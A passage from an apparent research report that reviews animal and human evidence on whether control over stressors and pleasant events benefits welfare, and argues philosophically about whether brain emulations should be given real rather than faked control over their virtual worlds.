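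The results from the first day only partly matched the team's predictions. Broadly as expected, part of the insula became less active under stress in the men who later felt more control, but not in the others. The team had also expected these men to produce less cortisol and to show more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex under stress. Instead, that region was less active in them than in the other men. Among men whose cortisol rose in response to the panel, those who later felt more control produced more total cortisol. Meier and colleagues suggest that a healthy response is a flexible one, in which cortisol helps a person prepare to act. This is plausible, but they proposed it only after their prediction about cortisol had failed. If both more and less cortisol can count as resilience, measuring cortisol does little to test the theory.

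Nobody in this study could control the noise and shocks, so the study cannot show what control does. It also cannot show that feeling in control protects anyone, since healthier men might be more inclined to feel in control. The team excluded women partly because the task it had adapted from rats does not work in females. Excluding them kept the study manageable but left open whether the sex difference found in rats also exists in people.

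### Executive monkeys and feedback

In Joseph Brady's 1958 experiment, "executive" monkeys died of ulcers, which seemed to show that control itself is harmful. The way Brady selected them may explain part of the result. But Jay Weiss, whose rats had done better with control, thought the task also mattered.

During six-hour shifts, an executive monkey had to press its lever at least once every 20 seconds to keep postponing the next shock. The only sign that a press had worked was that no shock came. Weiss proposed that ulcers become more likely the more often an animal tries to cope, and less likely the more clearly it can tell that its efforts have succeeded. The monkeys were pressing often and getting very little feedback.

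In 1971, Weiss tested both parts of this idea on rats. Rats with control developed far fewer ulcers when a tone followed each successful response than when there was no tone. But when the response that turned off the danger also brought a brief shock, rats with control developed more ulcers than their yoked partners. This showed that control can harm an animal when every use of it is punished. Weiss did not repeat Brady's experiment on monkeys, so he could not show how much of the original result came from the selection and how much from the lack of feedback.

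Weiss's findings also weaken the claim that control leaves the body's stress response unchanged, because control usually reduced ulcers in his rats. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that some studies using other procedures have found differences in stress hormones between controllable and uncontrollable shock. The finding of equal hormone levels in male rats may therefore hold only for shocks like those in the wheel experiment.

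### How far the account generalises

Prefrontal inhibition of the raphe is well supported in male rats, and experiments with D1 blockers suggest that females have a usable version of it. Some evidence points to a counterpart in people, but none shows that it protects them in the same way. The account cannot explain the results in flies, which have no prefrontal cortex. If control really protected the flies, animals must have evolved more than one way to benefit from it.

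The claim that passivity needs no learning fits rats under prolonged shock but not the zebrafish, which stop because their efforts fail. Maier and Seligman's two theories may therefore describe different routes to passivity, and one species could have both. Human students who gave up after a few insoluble puzzles were probably more like the zebrafish than the rats.

An operator could not infer that an emulation benefits from control just because it has control and uses it. A faithful emulation of a female rat would turn a virtual wheel efficiently and have less stress hormone in its simulated blood than a yoked copy, but it would become just as helpless as the copy.

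## Whether captive animals benefit from control when nothing painful happens

The shock experiments show that control can protect an animal from harm, but not that an animal needs control when nothing is harming it. Seligman and Maier's untreated dogs had no shocks to control, and they later escaped as well as the dogs that had learned to press a panel. The brain research doesn't show this need either, because control calms an overexcited raphe, and an animal in a safe, warm cage may not have one. Such an animal might lose nothing if none of its acts had any effect.

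To test whether animals benefit from control when nothing painful happens, researchers have to give them control over something milder than shock, ideally something pleasant. This makes the yoked comparison harder to interpret. A shock is always unwelcome, but heat from a lamp is welcome only when an animal is cold. A monkey that controls the lamp can turn it on when it is cold, while its yoked partner gets the same heat at the same times, whether or not it is cold. If the first monkey does better, it may have benefited from being in control, or only from being warm at the right time.

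Browning and Veit (2025), in *Animal Welfare, Agency, and Animal–Computer Interaction*, call a benefit of agency direct if exercising agency is rewarding in itself, and indirect if doing so only gets the animal something it enjoys. An operator who could predict exactly when an emulation would want heat could supply the indirect benefit without giving the emulation any control, but the direct benefit would require control, or at least the feeling of it.

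### Noise, light and music

Loud noise is unpleasant but, unlike shock, not painful. In *The effects of control over high intensity noise on plasma cortisol levels*, Hanson, Larson and Snowdon (1976) studied 24 young rhesus monkeys, using a 100-decibel recording of power tools, heavy machinery and pneumatic drills. One group learned to stop the noise by pressing a lever. A second group heard as much noise but could not stop it, and a third heard none.

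In the tests, the noise played for four periods of 13 minutes. The monkeys with control got their lever only at the end of each period and pressed it within a few seconds, so they heard almost exactly as much noise as the monkeys without control. Yet their levels of the stress hormone cortisol did not differ from those of monkeys that had heard no noise, while levels in the monkeys without control rose significantly. In the wheel experiments, by contrast, male rats' stress hormones rose just as high with control as without it.

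In *Recent Literature on the Non-Auditory Effects of Noise*, a compilation for the US Environmental Protection Agency that reprints the paper, Dufour (1977) judged the experiment fairly well controlled. But the lever may have signalled relief as well as giving the monkeys control, because it appeared only when the noise was about to stop. The second group got no such signal during the tests. Control had significant effects on only two of 13 kinds of social behaviour. One was social contact, which was lower in monkeys that could not stop the noise.

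People react to such noise in a similar way. *Controllable and uncontrollable stress in humans* describes ten healthy volunteers who heard 100-decibel noise on two days and could control it on only one of them. After the noise they couldn't control, they reported feeling more helpless, tense and depressed, and had more ACTH, the hormone that triggers the release of cortisol.

Extra light and warmth provide a better test of whether animals benefit from controlling something pleasant. In *The psychology of control*, Buchanan-Smith and Badihi (2012) gave 12 pairs of common marmosets, a small South American monkey, control over an extra light that also gave off heat. Another 12 yoked pairs got the same light changes but couldn't control them, and 12 more pairs got no extra light. Judging by the marmosets' activity and scent marking, the light improved their welfare even when they couldn't control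 it, but improved it more when they could.

This marmoset study is among the best evidence that control helps when nothing unpleasant is happening. However, the benefit may have come from better-timed light and heat rather than from control itself. Both groups got the same total amount of light, but only the marmosets with control could have light and heat when they wanted them.

However, Drewsen (1985), in *Auditory stimulation and control as sources of environmental enrichment*, found that giving rhesus monkeys control over music had no clear benefit or harm, judging by their behaviour and cortisol. A group of six adults could start and stop recorded jazz piano with two levers, for two hours a day on four days a week. Four monkeys in the next room heard whatever the first group played, and three others had levers that did nothing. The monkeys with working levers played some music in every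 session over the nine weeks.

The monkeys with control did threaten each other more during the weeks with music, while the yoked monkeys did so less. Observers also noticed that the yoked monkeys often shook their cages when the music came on, which they could not predict. However, all six monkeys with control lived together, so one quarrelsome animal could have changed the result for the whole group. Drewsen also suggests that music may not matter to monkeys, in which case the experiment provides little evidence about control over things that do.

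A nine-week experiment on laying hens also had mixed results. Hens in six pens could peck keys to get extra food and light, while hens in six yoked pens got the same extras regardless of what they did. The yoked hens rested and preened more, which the experimenters took as a sign of mild stress. But they also laid significantly more eggs and were no more aggressive.

### Growing up with control

Experiments on young animals suggest that the effects of having control can last after the animal is moved somewhere else. If control only helped an animal get food or light at the right moment, those effects should fade after the move.

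In a 1973 study, Justin Joffe and colleagues raised rats in cages with levers the animals could press for food, water and changes in lighting. Yoked rats grew up with the same events but no control over them. When the researchers later put the rats in an open arena, which rats tend to find frightening, those raised with control explored more and defecated less. Psychologists usually read both as signs of less fear.

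Susan Mineka, Megan Gunnar and Maribeth Champoux found much the same in rhesus monkeys. According to Drewsen, monkeys raised with control over food, water and treats were less fearful and more exploratory in new situations than yoked monkeys or monkeys raised in ordinary laboratory conditions. Observers and caretakers also found the monkeys with control friendlier.

The ordinary laboratory monkeys had no special stressor to recover from, so the comparison with them suggests that control benefited the monkeys that had it, rather than just cancelling a harm. Getting treats at convenient times cannot directly explain how a monkey later behaves in a strange room. It might explain this indirectly, since an infant that always eats when it is hungry could grow into a calmer monkey. But it seems at least as likely that the young monkeys had learned that their actions get results, and so were more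 willing to try things.

These effects come from how the animals were raised. An emulation of an adult mouse would start with whatever the original mouse had learned while growing up, so the experiments apply most directly to emulations that operators run from infancy.

### Choosing for its own sake

Experimenters can separate the direct benefit of control from the indirect one by giving an animal what it would have chosen. Englund and Cronin describe an experiment by Perdue and colleagues that came close to this. Monkeys picked one of two icons on a screen. One let them choose the order of a set of computer tasks, and the other had the computer set the order. The monkeys preferred to choose, even when the computer repeated the order they had chosen before.

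A monkey's favourite order might change from day to day, so the copied order could sometimes have been a little worse than a fresh choice, but that advantage seems too small to explain the preference. In related work by Beran and colleagues, capuchin monkeys also did better at tasks when they had chosen the order, even though the assigned order matched their known preferences. These capuchins already had plenty of choice and control in their living quarters.

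Monkeys will even pass up a preferred option to keep another available. Perdue and Brown offered capuchins two icons that differed in risk but gave the same reward overall. After each choice, the icon the monkey had not picked shrank, and it would eventually vanish if the monkey kept ignoring it. The capuchins sometimes picked the icon they liked less, which restored it to full size.

Browning and Veit cite simpler evidence from experiments in which primates and rodents pressed a light switch whether the light started on or off. If the animals had only wanted light, they would have pressed the switch only in the dark.

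Zoo animals also seem to benefit from access to places they hardly use. When polar bears could enter their private dens, they played together more and made fewer of the repetitive movements, such as pacing, that often accompany poor welfare. Yet they used the dens only 2% more of the time, and Englund and Cronin think the bears benefited from having the choice rather than from the dens. Gorillas and chimpanzees showed signs of a better emotional state when they could choose between indoor and outdoor areas.

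That may be right, but time spent is a poor measure of how much an animal values a place. In another experiment they cite, mink with access to both a nest box and a swimming bath spent far more time in the nest box. But they worked much harder to reach the bath, and their cortisol rose only when they were denied the bath. A den could matter a great deal to a bear for the few minutes when it wants to get away from the others. An open door provides both a choice and a refuge, so we cannot tell which of them helped by comparing open doors with closed ones.

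Many animals will also work for food they could get for free, a habit called contrafreeloading. In a 1969 experiment by Neuringer, summarised in the Refinement Database, pigeons pecked a disk for grain and rats pressed a lever for pellets while the same food was freely available. According to Browning and Veit, maned wolves spent a lot of time searching for scattered food when they could have eaten from a tray.

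### Boredom, novelty and instinct

A captive animal may press a lever because it has nothing else to do. If so, it benefits from being occupied rather than from control, and an operator could perhaps relieve its boredom with scheduled entertainment. Boredom could explain much of the contrafreeloading and some of the use of light switches. It cannot easily explain why the monkeys preferred to choose the task order, because they had tasks to do whichever icon they picked.

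New things also attract attention for a while. Drewsen's monkeys pressed their levers less and less over the nine weeks, perhaps because the novelty faded, but they went on playing about as much music as before. Most of the presses that disappeared had no effect, such as those in the ten seconds after the music had started, when the levers were switched off. So the monkeys stayed interested in using the levers to play music after they had lost some interest in merely pressing them.

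Instinct is most plausible as an explanation for the wolves. They may have evolved an urge to search for food even when their tray is full, in which case searching matters to them whether or not they value control. A monkey is unlikely to have an instinct to put computer tasks in order. Browning and Veit conclude that the more sophisticated experiments leave some room for agency to matter in its own right, which seems fair. But an animal can prefer to have a choice without suffering when it has none.

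The evidence is also thin. *Updating the Five Provisions* (Littlewood, Beausoleil and Mellor, 2026) cites a scoping review (a survey of existing research) of experiments that compared animals with and without a choice. Most found better behaviour and physiology with a choice, but the reviewers described the body of evidence as small and limited to few kinds of animal. Browning and Veit report that a review of such experiments could not separate direct from indirect benefits.

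Most of the research is on primates. Englund and Cronin point out that primates tend to have complicated social lives and varied diets and habitats, any of which might make them unusually sensitive to choice. Alternatively, scientists may have looked harder for the effect in primates. We should therefore be more careful about applying these results to an emulated mouse than to an emulated monkey or person.

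More choice is not always better. People sometimes do worse when they have too many options, but nobody knows whether other animals do too. Animals can also make harmful choices, such as eating too much of an unhealthy food.

The indirect benefit of control doesn't depend on settling these questions. Browning and Veit describe saki monkeys that could enter tubes to turn on sounds or videos. The monkeys often chose sounds the experimenters had not expected them to like, such as traffic. Keepers choosing for the monkeys would probably have left out the traffic. An operator who designs a world for an emulated animal is likely to make similar mistakes, and giving the animal control is one way to find and correct them.

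### When control is taken away

In the second part of Hanson's experiment, the lever stopped working for the monkeys that had controlled the noise. Their cortisol rose to about the level of the monkeys that had never had control. The three-year-olds among them also became more aggressive than the monkeys in any other group. Charles Stroebel's monkeys had also deteriorated after losing their lever.

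Both experiments began with something unpleasant. The animal evidence on losing something good is very limited. In *The effects of increased space, complexity and choice, together with their loss*, Badihi, Morris and Buchanan-Smith (2007) concluded that losing a larger and more complex enclosure might harm marmosets' behaviour and their relations with each other. But they studied only one family, which lost space as well as choice. Englund and Cronin list the removal of choice among the questions that most need research, since zoos and laboratories will often have to take choices away.

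The best-known warning comes from an experiment on people, reported by the psychologist Richard Schulz in 1976. He divided 40 residents of a retirement home into four groups. One group decided when students visited and how long they stayed. A second had no say but knew the times in advance, a third got visits at random, and a fourth got none. By the end, both the residents who controlled the visits and those who only knew when to expect them were healthier and happier than the residents with random visits or none.

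After the students stopped coming, Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed the residents for three and a half years and found that the benefits had not lasted. The two groups that had improved declined sharply, while the other two remained stable.

The design of this study cannot show that losing control is harmful, although people often cite it as proof. Residents who had known the visiting times but never controlled them also declined. Like the residents who had control, they had lost visits they could look forward to. Losing company does not fully explain the decline, because the residents with random visits also lost their visitors and did not decline in the same way. Perhaps people suffer when they lose something pleasant that they have learned to count on. Each group had only about ten people, so a few illnesses could have changed the averages considerably.

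Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin had a better result at a nursing home in the United States. Staff encouraged some residents to make more of their own decisions and gave each of them a plant to look after, while nurses watered the other residents' plants. A year and a half later, the residents with more responsibility were still doing better. Unlike the students' visits, their responsibility had not ended on a fixed date. An operator who gave emulated animals control as a trial would therefore need a plan for what happens to them when the trial ends.

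### Choice in animal welfare standards

Standards for the care of captive animals have moved towards choice and control faster than the evidence has grown. For decades the most influential list was John Webster's Five Freedoms. Most of them are freedoms from harms such as hunger, pain and fear, but the fifth was the freedom to exhibit natural behaviour. According to Littlewood, Beausoleil and Mellor, Webster has recently changed the fifth to "freedom of choice". He reasons that choice respects an animal's autonomy more, and that animals should be able to improve their lives through what they do.

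The Five Domains Model, dating from 1994, is a framework for judging how an animal experiences its life. An assessor gathers evidence about the animal's nutrition, physical environment, health and behaviour, and uses it to infer the fifth domain, mental state. In 2020, the model's developers renamed the fourth domain from "Behavior" to "Behavioral Interactions", meaning interactions with the environment, other animals and people. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the developers had privately thought of it as "The Agency Domain" for several years. In 2023, Littlewood's group proposed assessing this domain by the choice, control and challenge available to the animal.

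An assessor interested in agency asks whether a pacing animal could do anything else, not just whether it is active. Littlewood and colleagues also warn against treating toys and puzzles as a cure for bad conditions. They mention bottlenose dolphins that did not engage with toys while isolated in quarantine.

The Five Provisions, a companion list from 2016, set out what keepers should supply. In June 2026, Littlewood, Beausoleil and Mellor proposed renaming the fourth provision from "Appropriate Behaviour" to "Appropriate Choices". For them, "appropriate" sets two conditions:

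- The animal must have genuine control, so that what it does leads to meaningful outcomes. If its attempts to change its surroundings have no effect, it is not making meaningful choices, however varied its behaviour.
- The challenge must suit the animal's mental and physical abilities. Trivial choices do not engage it, and impossibly complex ones may frustrate it.

A virtual world would fail the condition of genuine control if it were full of objects that an emulated mouse could push about without affecting its food, warmth or company. The condition may be a little too strict. Under the proposal, options with the same consequences are not genuine choices, yet pigeons, rats and monkeys prefer two options to one even when the reward is identical. Either these animals get something from choosing that the proposal does not count, or their preference is weak evidence about their welfare.

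Zoos have begun to put the idea into practice. Neufuss, Pullen and colleagues (2026) include choice and control among the nine categories of measures in *Developing and validating a holistic welfare assessment tool for zoo-housed great apes*, which they tried out on chimpanzees at seven zoos in the UK and Ireland. But the spread of such standards adds little to the case that animals need control, because their developers rely largely on the experiments described above, and adopting a standard does not test it. Littlewood, Beausoleil and Mellor themselves insist that keepers provide choices, and that success is measured by what the animal experiences.

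## Whether control must be real or only believed

If success depends only on what an animal experiences, an operator may not have to give an emulation any control, as long as the emulation believes it has some. Perceived control is the belief or feeling of having control, whether or not one has it. Experiments on people suggest that the belief can do some good by itself.

### Experiments on perceived control

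In the late 1960s the American psychologists David Glass and Jerome Singer began to study how people cope with city noise. They mixed recordings of people speaking Spanish and Armenian with the sounds of a typewriter, a desk calculator and a duplicating machine, and played the mixture in bursts over 24 minutes at up to 108 decibels. Their summary of about two dozen experiments appears in the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Proceedings of the International Congress on Noise as a Public Health Problem* (1973).

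People soon got used to the noise. In the first part of a number-checking task, the 18 people who heard it at 108 decibels averaged 3.28 errors, the 20 who heard it at 56 decibels averaged 3.30, and the ten who heard none averaged 2.80. But afterwards, people who had heard the noise did worse at proofreading and gave up sooner on puzzles they didn't know were unsolvable.

The experimenters gave some people a switch that would end the noise, and told them they could press it but that it would be better not to. They didn't press it, so they heard the same noise as people without a switch. Yet the noise hardly affected them afterwards, and they kept trying the insoluble puzzles for longer than the others did. Glass and Singer thought that people without a switch came to feel helpless and so made less effort later.

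If the switch worked, the participants had real control, because pressing it would have ended the noise. But nobody pressed it, so a disconnected switch would have produced the same results. The benefit during the experiment must have come from believing they could stop the noise.

A switch that can stop an unpleasant noise is still better than a dummy switch. The psychologist Suzanne Miller proposed in 1979 that control helps because it sets a limit on how bad things can get. Someone with a working switch can tolerate the noise because she knows she can stop it if it becomes unbearable. A dummy switch gives her the same confidence, but it won't stop the noise when she needs it to.

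In 1970 James Geer, Gerald Davison and Robert Gatchel tested the effect of a false belief in control. They gave 40 students a series of six-second shocks and had them press a switch as soon as each one began. They then told half the students that pressing fast would shorten the next ten shocks, and told the others only that those shocks would be shorter. In fact all ten lasted three seconds, however fast the students pressed. Students who believed they had control showed fewer spontaneous changes in sweating and reacted less when a shock began.

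Their belief had some apparent support, because the shocks did get shorter. Sweating is also only an indirect sign of distress, and other results suggest that false belief has limited effects. In the study by Meier and colleagues, men tried to stop noise and shocks that ended at preset times. The cue to press a key appeared between 0.75 and 4.75 seconds before the end, so a press could seem to work. Yet anxiety and low mood rose about as much during the task in the men who felt more control as in the others.

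Even real control does not always help. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Averill (1983) looks back on his review from ten years earlier, in which he distinguished three ways to control something unpleasant: acting on it, understanding it better, and choosing among alternatives. Each sometimes reduced stress, sometimes increased it, and sometimes made no difference.

### Editing the emulation instead of its world

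An operator may not even need to provide a lever that seems to work. Stimulating the prefrontal cortex protected yoked rats, even though their wheels did nothing. An operator could likewise keep the equivalent neurons in an emulation active during stress, or turn down its serotonin cells. Either edit would probably take less work than programming bedding that shreds and doors that open, so an operator would need a reason to change the environment rather than the emulation.

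The edit might not do enough. Rats that can control shocks still lose some of their preference for sugar water, so an edit that copied the effects of control would presumably leave that harm in place. It also would not provide whatever monkeys get from choosing the order of their tasks. An emulation whose brain treated every stressor as controllable might also exhaust itself struggling against things it could not change.

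But someone who favours the shortcut can reply that an operator with full access to an emulation might also be able to remove its boredom, its frustration and its wish to choose. Whether anything would then be missing depends on what makes a life go well. Philosophers often follow Derek Parfit in sorting theories of well-being into three kinds.

On the first theory, welfare consists of pleasant and unpleasant feelings, so an edited emulation that feels as good as it would with control has lost nothing. A supporter of this theory can object only that the operator might misjudge how the emulation feels. This worry is serious because the rat experiments mostly measured behaviour, and a rat that escapes again may not feel better.

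According to desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that one gets what one wants. If an emulated person wants to make her own decisions, an edit that removes only her distress leaves that desire unsatisfied. The operator could also delete the desire, and if only present desires count, she would then lose nothing by lacking control. Many philosophers resist that conclusion because the same reasoning implies that a prisoner who no longer wants freedom loses nothing by being locked up.

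In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) describe a fictional emulation called Emma, whose makers fear that she could be dangerous and erase beliefs and goals that conflict with their plans. If asked, she might say she was happy to file taxes without pay. Bradley and Saad argue that brainwashing a human like this would generally be wrong, and that consent means little when it results from earlier manipulation. The argument is strong for an emulated person but much weaker for an emulated mouse, which presumably has no views about how its desires were formed.

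Objective-list theories hold that some things are good for us whether or not we enjoy or want them. The usual examples are knowledge, friendship and achievement, and some philosophers add autonomy, or running one's own life. Changing an emulation's feelings could not replace these goods. This is the clearest answer to the shortcut, but it will persuade only those who already count autonomy among them. Philosophers also drew up these lists with people in mind, so anyone applying them to mice would need a separate argument that mice benefit from autonomy.

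### The experience machine

The best-known argument that how a life feels is not all that matters comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experience she liked. She would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, convinced she was writing a great novel or making a friend. He thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, for three reasons. We want to do things, not just experience doing them. We want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is no particular kind of person. And the machine would confine us to a reality that people had made.

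The first reason applies directly to fake control. An emulation in a convincing open loop would think it was baking bread or winning an argument, even though nothing it did had any effect.

Nozick's critics doubt that people refuse to plug in because they value reality. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave. When he told them nothing about the life outside, 46% chose to stay. When he told them that their real life was in prison, 87% did. Some people who refuse to plug in may therefore just prefer the life they know, which for an emulation might always have been virtual.

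However, in the first version 54% of the students chose to leave a life they knew for one they knew nothing about. Attachment to the familiar doesn't easily explain that choice. People who think only feelings matter have a better reply, which is that wanting something doesn't make it good for us. People may want contact with reality because it has usually served them well, and go on wanting it even where it would not. The thought experiment makes the view that only feelings matter less attractive but doesn't refute it, and it tells us little about animals that cannot consider the question.

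### Whether control over a virtual world is real

Nozick's third reason would count against every virtual environment, even one that gave the emulation a great deal of control. David Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) that virtual objects are real. On his view, a virtual lamp is a data structure that exists and has effects, and an emulation that pulls a virtual switch really changes the lamp. Chalmers also points out that the experience machine runs a programme fixed in advance, while people in virtual reality can make choices that affect what happens. Nozick's first reason therefore does not apply to a closed loop.

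Other philosophers, including Neil McDonnell and Nathan Wildman, consider virtual objects fictional. For them, the computer is a prop in a game of make-believe, like a stick used as a sword, and no lamp exists. Whether the emulation has control does not depend on who is right. Even if the lamp is fictional, the emulation's act changes the computer's state, which changes what the emulation senses. If simulated heat causes it real discomfort, the switch gives it real control over that discomfort.

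*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) makes a similar point about simulated water, which does not wet the computer but may make a virtual body float or feel cool within the simulation. For an emulated mouse, what matters is whether the virtual water can cool it.

Control over a virtual world does not extend beyond it, and some things in that world may not be what they seem. For example, an emulated person might work hard to win the affection of a companion that is only a program following a script. She would have influenced the program, but she would be wrong to think she had made a friend.

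### The day that runs twice

Suppose an emulated woman spends a day in a virtual house. She lights the stove when she gets cold, bakes bread, and comforts an emulated friend. The software is deterministic, so the same starting state and the same input always produce the same activity. The operator records every signal that reaches her senses. That night the operator resets her to her state that morning and runs her again, using the recording as her input instead of running the house and the friend.

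She will live through the same day. She starts in the same state as before and receives the same input, so she does the same thing. The next recorded input is what followed that act the first time, so it again fits what she has just done. The same is true at each later moment. When she lights the stove, she feels warmth, and when she speaks to her friend, she hears an answer.

But she has lost all control over what she senses. If a software fault had stopped her hand on its way to the stove, the room would have stayed cold on the first day, but on the second she would have felt the warmth anyway. Her sensations on the second day would be the same whatever she did, so their contingency on her actions is zero.

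In effect, she is a yoked subject whose partner is her own earlier self. An ordinary yoked rat can learn that its wheel does nothing, because the shocks do not stop when the rat turns it. The woman never gets that evidence, because her input always matches her actions. Whatever in her brain detects control would therefore detect it on both days and protect her equally well.

Kanai and Ma hold that a system carries out a computation only if it would also respond correctly to other inputs, which a device that plays back a single recorded run would not do. On the second day, the woman's brain would still react if a different signal arrived, but her surroundings would not respond correctly to different inputs. If consciousness depends only on how her brain works, the second day feels exactly like the first. Kanai and Ma allow that the relevant system might include the body and the world, in which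 case the second day might feel different, or she might not be conscious at all.

If the two days feel the same, a theory based on feelings implies that she has lost nothing. A desire theory gives a mixed answer. She wanted to be warm, and she feels warm. But she also wanted to comfort her friend, and on the second day there is no friend to comfort, so that desire goes unsatisfied even though she will never know. On an objective-list theory she loses more, because she achieves nothing that day and many of her beliefs about what she is doing are false.

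Her choices shaped the first run, and what she achieved in it stands. One might object that they also shaped the second day, because the recording contains their results, but the second run achieves nothing more, since the friend received comfort only once.

An emulated mouse in the same position would lose much less. It might want warmth and food without caring whether it had caused them, and it would feel warm and fed. It would clearly be missing something only if acting effectively is good for mice in itself.

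### Acting without alternatives

The second day resembles a famous case in the philosophy of free will, which Harry Frankfurt described in 1969. A man, Jones, is deciding whether to do something. Another man, Black, wants him to do it and can make him, but will step in only if Jones is about to decide otherwise. Jones decides by himself to do it, so Black never acts. Frankfurt argued that Jones is responsible for what he did, even though he could not have done anything else.

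Jones's decision produces his act, while the woman's acts on the second day do not produce the warmth or the friend's answer. She may therefore lose something even if Jones loses nothing important by lacking alternatives. A closer parallel to Jones would be a closed loop with a backup, in which an emulated mouse turns off a heat lamp with a lever, but the operator would have turned it off at the same moment if the mouse had not.

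| Case | Does the act cause the outcome? | Would a different act have changed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary closed loop | Yes | Yes |
| Closed loop with a backup | Yes | No |
| Second run of the recorded day | No | No |

The philosopher John Martin Fischer calls the ability to bring about alternatives regulative control, and says that an agent such as Jones, who only steers his own behaviour, has guidance control. The mouse with the backup does turn off the lamp itself, but it has no regulative control over whether the lamp goes off. If getting things done oneself is all that matters, the mouse loses nothing, but if it matters to be able to make a difference, the mouse loses that ability even on days when it presses the lever. The woman on her second day cannot make a difference either, and she also gets nothing done herself. If getting things done oneself matters, her day is worse than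 the mouse's.

### When the emulation tests its control

The second run deceives the woman perfectly only because it repeats the first exactly. If one stray signal made her turn her head a little further than before, the recorded scene would not shift to match, and she could soon notice that something was wrong. An operator who wanted to give an emulation new experiences would have no recording that matched its actions, and would have to fake control in some other way.

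*Illusion of Control* reports that people who are trying to obtain an outcome often believe they control it when they don't, while people who set out to assess their control often judge correctly that they have none. It proposes that this is because people trying to obtain the outcome act more often. Someone who presses a button at almost every opportunity rarely sees what happens when she doesn't press it. An emulated mouse could make the same mistake about a dummy lever, but it would have a chance to find out that the lever did nothing whenever it slept, ate or lost interest.

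If the operator made the fake more convincing by having the lamp go off after a press and stay on otherwise, the lever would actually work. A lever that passes every test the emulation might try gives it real control, so the operator can reliably fake control only if they know in advance what the emulation will do, as in the second run, or can stop it from learning from its tests.

Emma's makers erase her memories, instil an aversion to examining her own values, and let her believe that she has escaped into the real world when she is still in a test. Such methods could keep an emulation from discovering that its levers did nothing, but the operator would have to keep tampering with its mind. Without the tampering, the emulation might suffer when it found out. Young monkeys that had controlled a noise produced more cortisol once their lever stopped working.

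Bradley and Saad argue that deception on this scale wrongs Emma even if lying is sometimes permissible, partly because the deception is not mainly for her benefit. An operator who faked control to comfort an emulated person could claim to be acting for her sake, as a doctor who prescribes a placebo might. That is a better excuse, but it would be much less convincing if the operator could have given her real control instead.

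The men in the experiment by Meier and colleagues had agreed to take part, and the researchers explained the study to them after their last appointment. An emulated person in a permanently faked world might never have agreed to it and might never learn the truth. She would make plans, take pride when they succeeded and blame herself when they failed, all because of a belief the operator knew to be false.

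An emulated mouse has no such plans and probably no expectation of honesty, so a dummy lever probably would not wrong it in the same way. The lever could still harm it. A mouse that had learned to rely on a dummy lever to turn off a heat lamp might keep pressing it while the lamp stayed on, instead of moving away.

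## The argument for requiring control in virtual environments, premise by premise

An operator who rejects fake control still has to decide whether to provide real control or none. The argument for requiring real control has five premises:

1. Some emulations may have welfare, meaning that their lives can go well or badly for them.
2. A faithful emulation inherits the processes by which control affects the welfare of the animal or person it copies.
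3. Control reduces some harms, and animals and people often value it for itself.
4. The operator decides whether an emulation has control.
5. Nothing the operator could provide instead does as well.

Therefore, operators should give emulations real control over things that matter to them.

None of the scientists or philosophers named so far makes the whole argument. Philosophers have defended premises 1 and 4, and experiments support much of premise 3. Premise 2 extends Sandberg's principle of analogy to control, a step he does not take himself. That extension, premise 5 and the conclusion are this report's inferences from other people's work. The conclusion also depends on a moral assumption, that someone who creates a being with needs, and who alone can meet those needs, ought to meet them if the burden is reasonable. Most people accept this about parents and pet owners.

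### Might an emulation have welfare?

Premise 1 is only that some emulations may have welfare, so a sceptic has to show that the chance is negligible. Bradley and Saad imagine a company that makes an emulation, Emma, by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, then runs the equivalent of millions of years of brain activity to correct the result. On present evidence, they think it reasonable to give an emulation like Emma at least a 50% chance of being conscious and having interests that count morally, and unreasonable to give less than a 1% chance that her interests matter as much as an ordinary person's. They point out that even 1% is far more risk than people would accept from an airline.

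These figures are judgments, and someone who agrees with Mandelbaum that consciousness may depend on the brain's particular hardware could put the chance lower. But she would have to be almost certain of a disputed theory to put it far below 1%.

In *The Interests of Digital Minds*, Bostrom (2018) imagines two pest exterminators who have nailed a building shut and are about to release the gas. One hears what might be knocking from inside. The other asks whether it was just the wind and, when his colleague can't be certain, tells him to start. Bostrom calls this reckless. If we are unsure whether a digital mind has anybody in it, he argues, we should take some precautions, especially easy and inexpensive ones.

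How much work and money control requires matters because the argument for it depends on several claims all being true. Suppose there is one chance in ten that an emulated mouse has welfare. If it does, there is an even chance that it has inherited whatever makes control good for mice, and if it has, an even chance that control would help it in the world where it lives. The chance that a lever would do the mouse any good is then one in 40. A chance that small may justify writing a few lines of code, but perhaps not doubling the budget of a research programme. For an emulated person, all three chances would probably be higher.

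The first chance is hard even to guess for today's emulated flies. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) quotes Michael Andregg, Eon's chief executive, as saying that nobody knows what his company's fly experiences but "we take the possibility seriously". An operator can decide about control without settling this, because the Eon fly could not benefit from control even if it felt something.

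### What an emulation would inherit

Premise 2 looks almost true by definition for a faithful emulation. If control protects a male rat because its prefrontal cortex restrains its raphe, a program that faithfully reproduces both regions and the pathway between them should respond to control in the same way. But a model could reproduce most of a brain well and still lack the parts that make control beneficial. After Eon's video, Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, called for careful definitions and agreed criteria for success. A model that walked, ate and groomed like a mouse could pass many tests without anyone learning whether it would benefit from control.

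The table lists what a model would probably need, judging by the experiments on rats, mice and fish. The last column is inferred, because nobody has built such a model.

| What happens in the animal | What a model would need | Likely result if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| It learns that its act ends the shock | Connections in the goal-directed system that change with experience | The emulation has control but never detects it |
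| Prolonged shock makes it passive and fearful | Serotonin, noradrenaline and the receptors they act on | The emulation does not become helpless as a rat does |
| Helplessness lasts a few days, then fades | Serotonin receptors that lose and regain their sensitivity | The effects end too soon or not at all |
| Earlier control protects it from later shock | Lasting changes in the prefrontal pathway to the raphe | Control helps only while the stressor lasts |
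| It stops struggling when struggling fails | Possibly glia that respond to failed efforts | The emulation struggles for too long |

A wiring diagram supplies very little of this. Electron microscopes show where the synapses are but hardly anything about which receptors they contain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that brain models still largely omit neuromodulators, and that sensors exist for only a small fraction of the brain's hundreds of neuromodulators.

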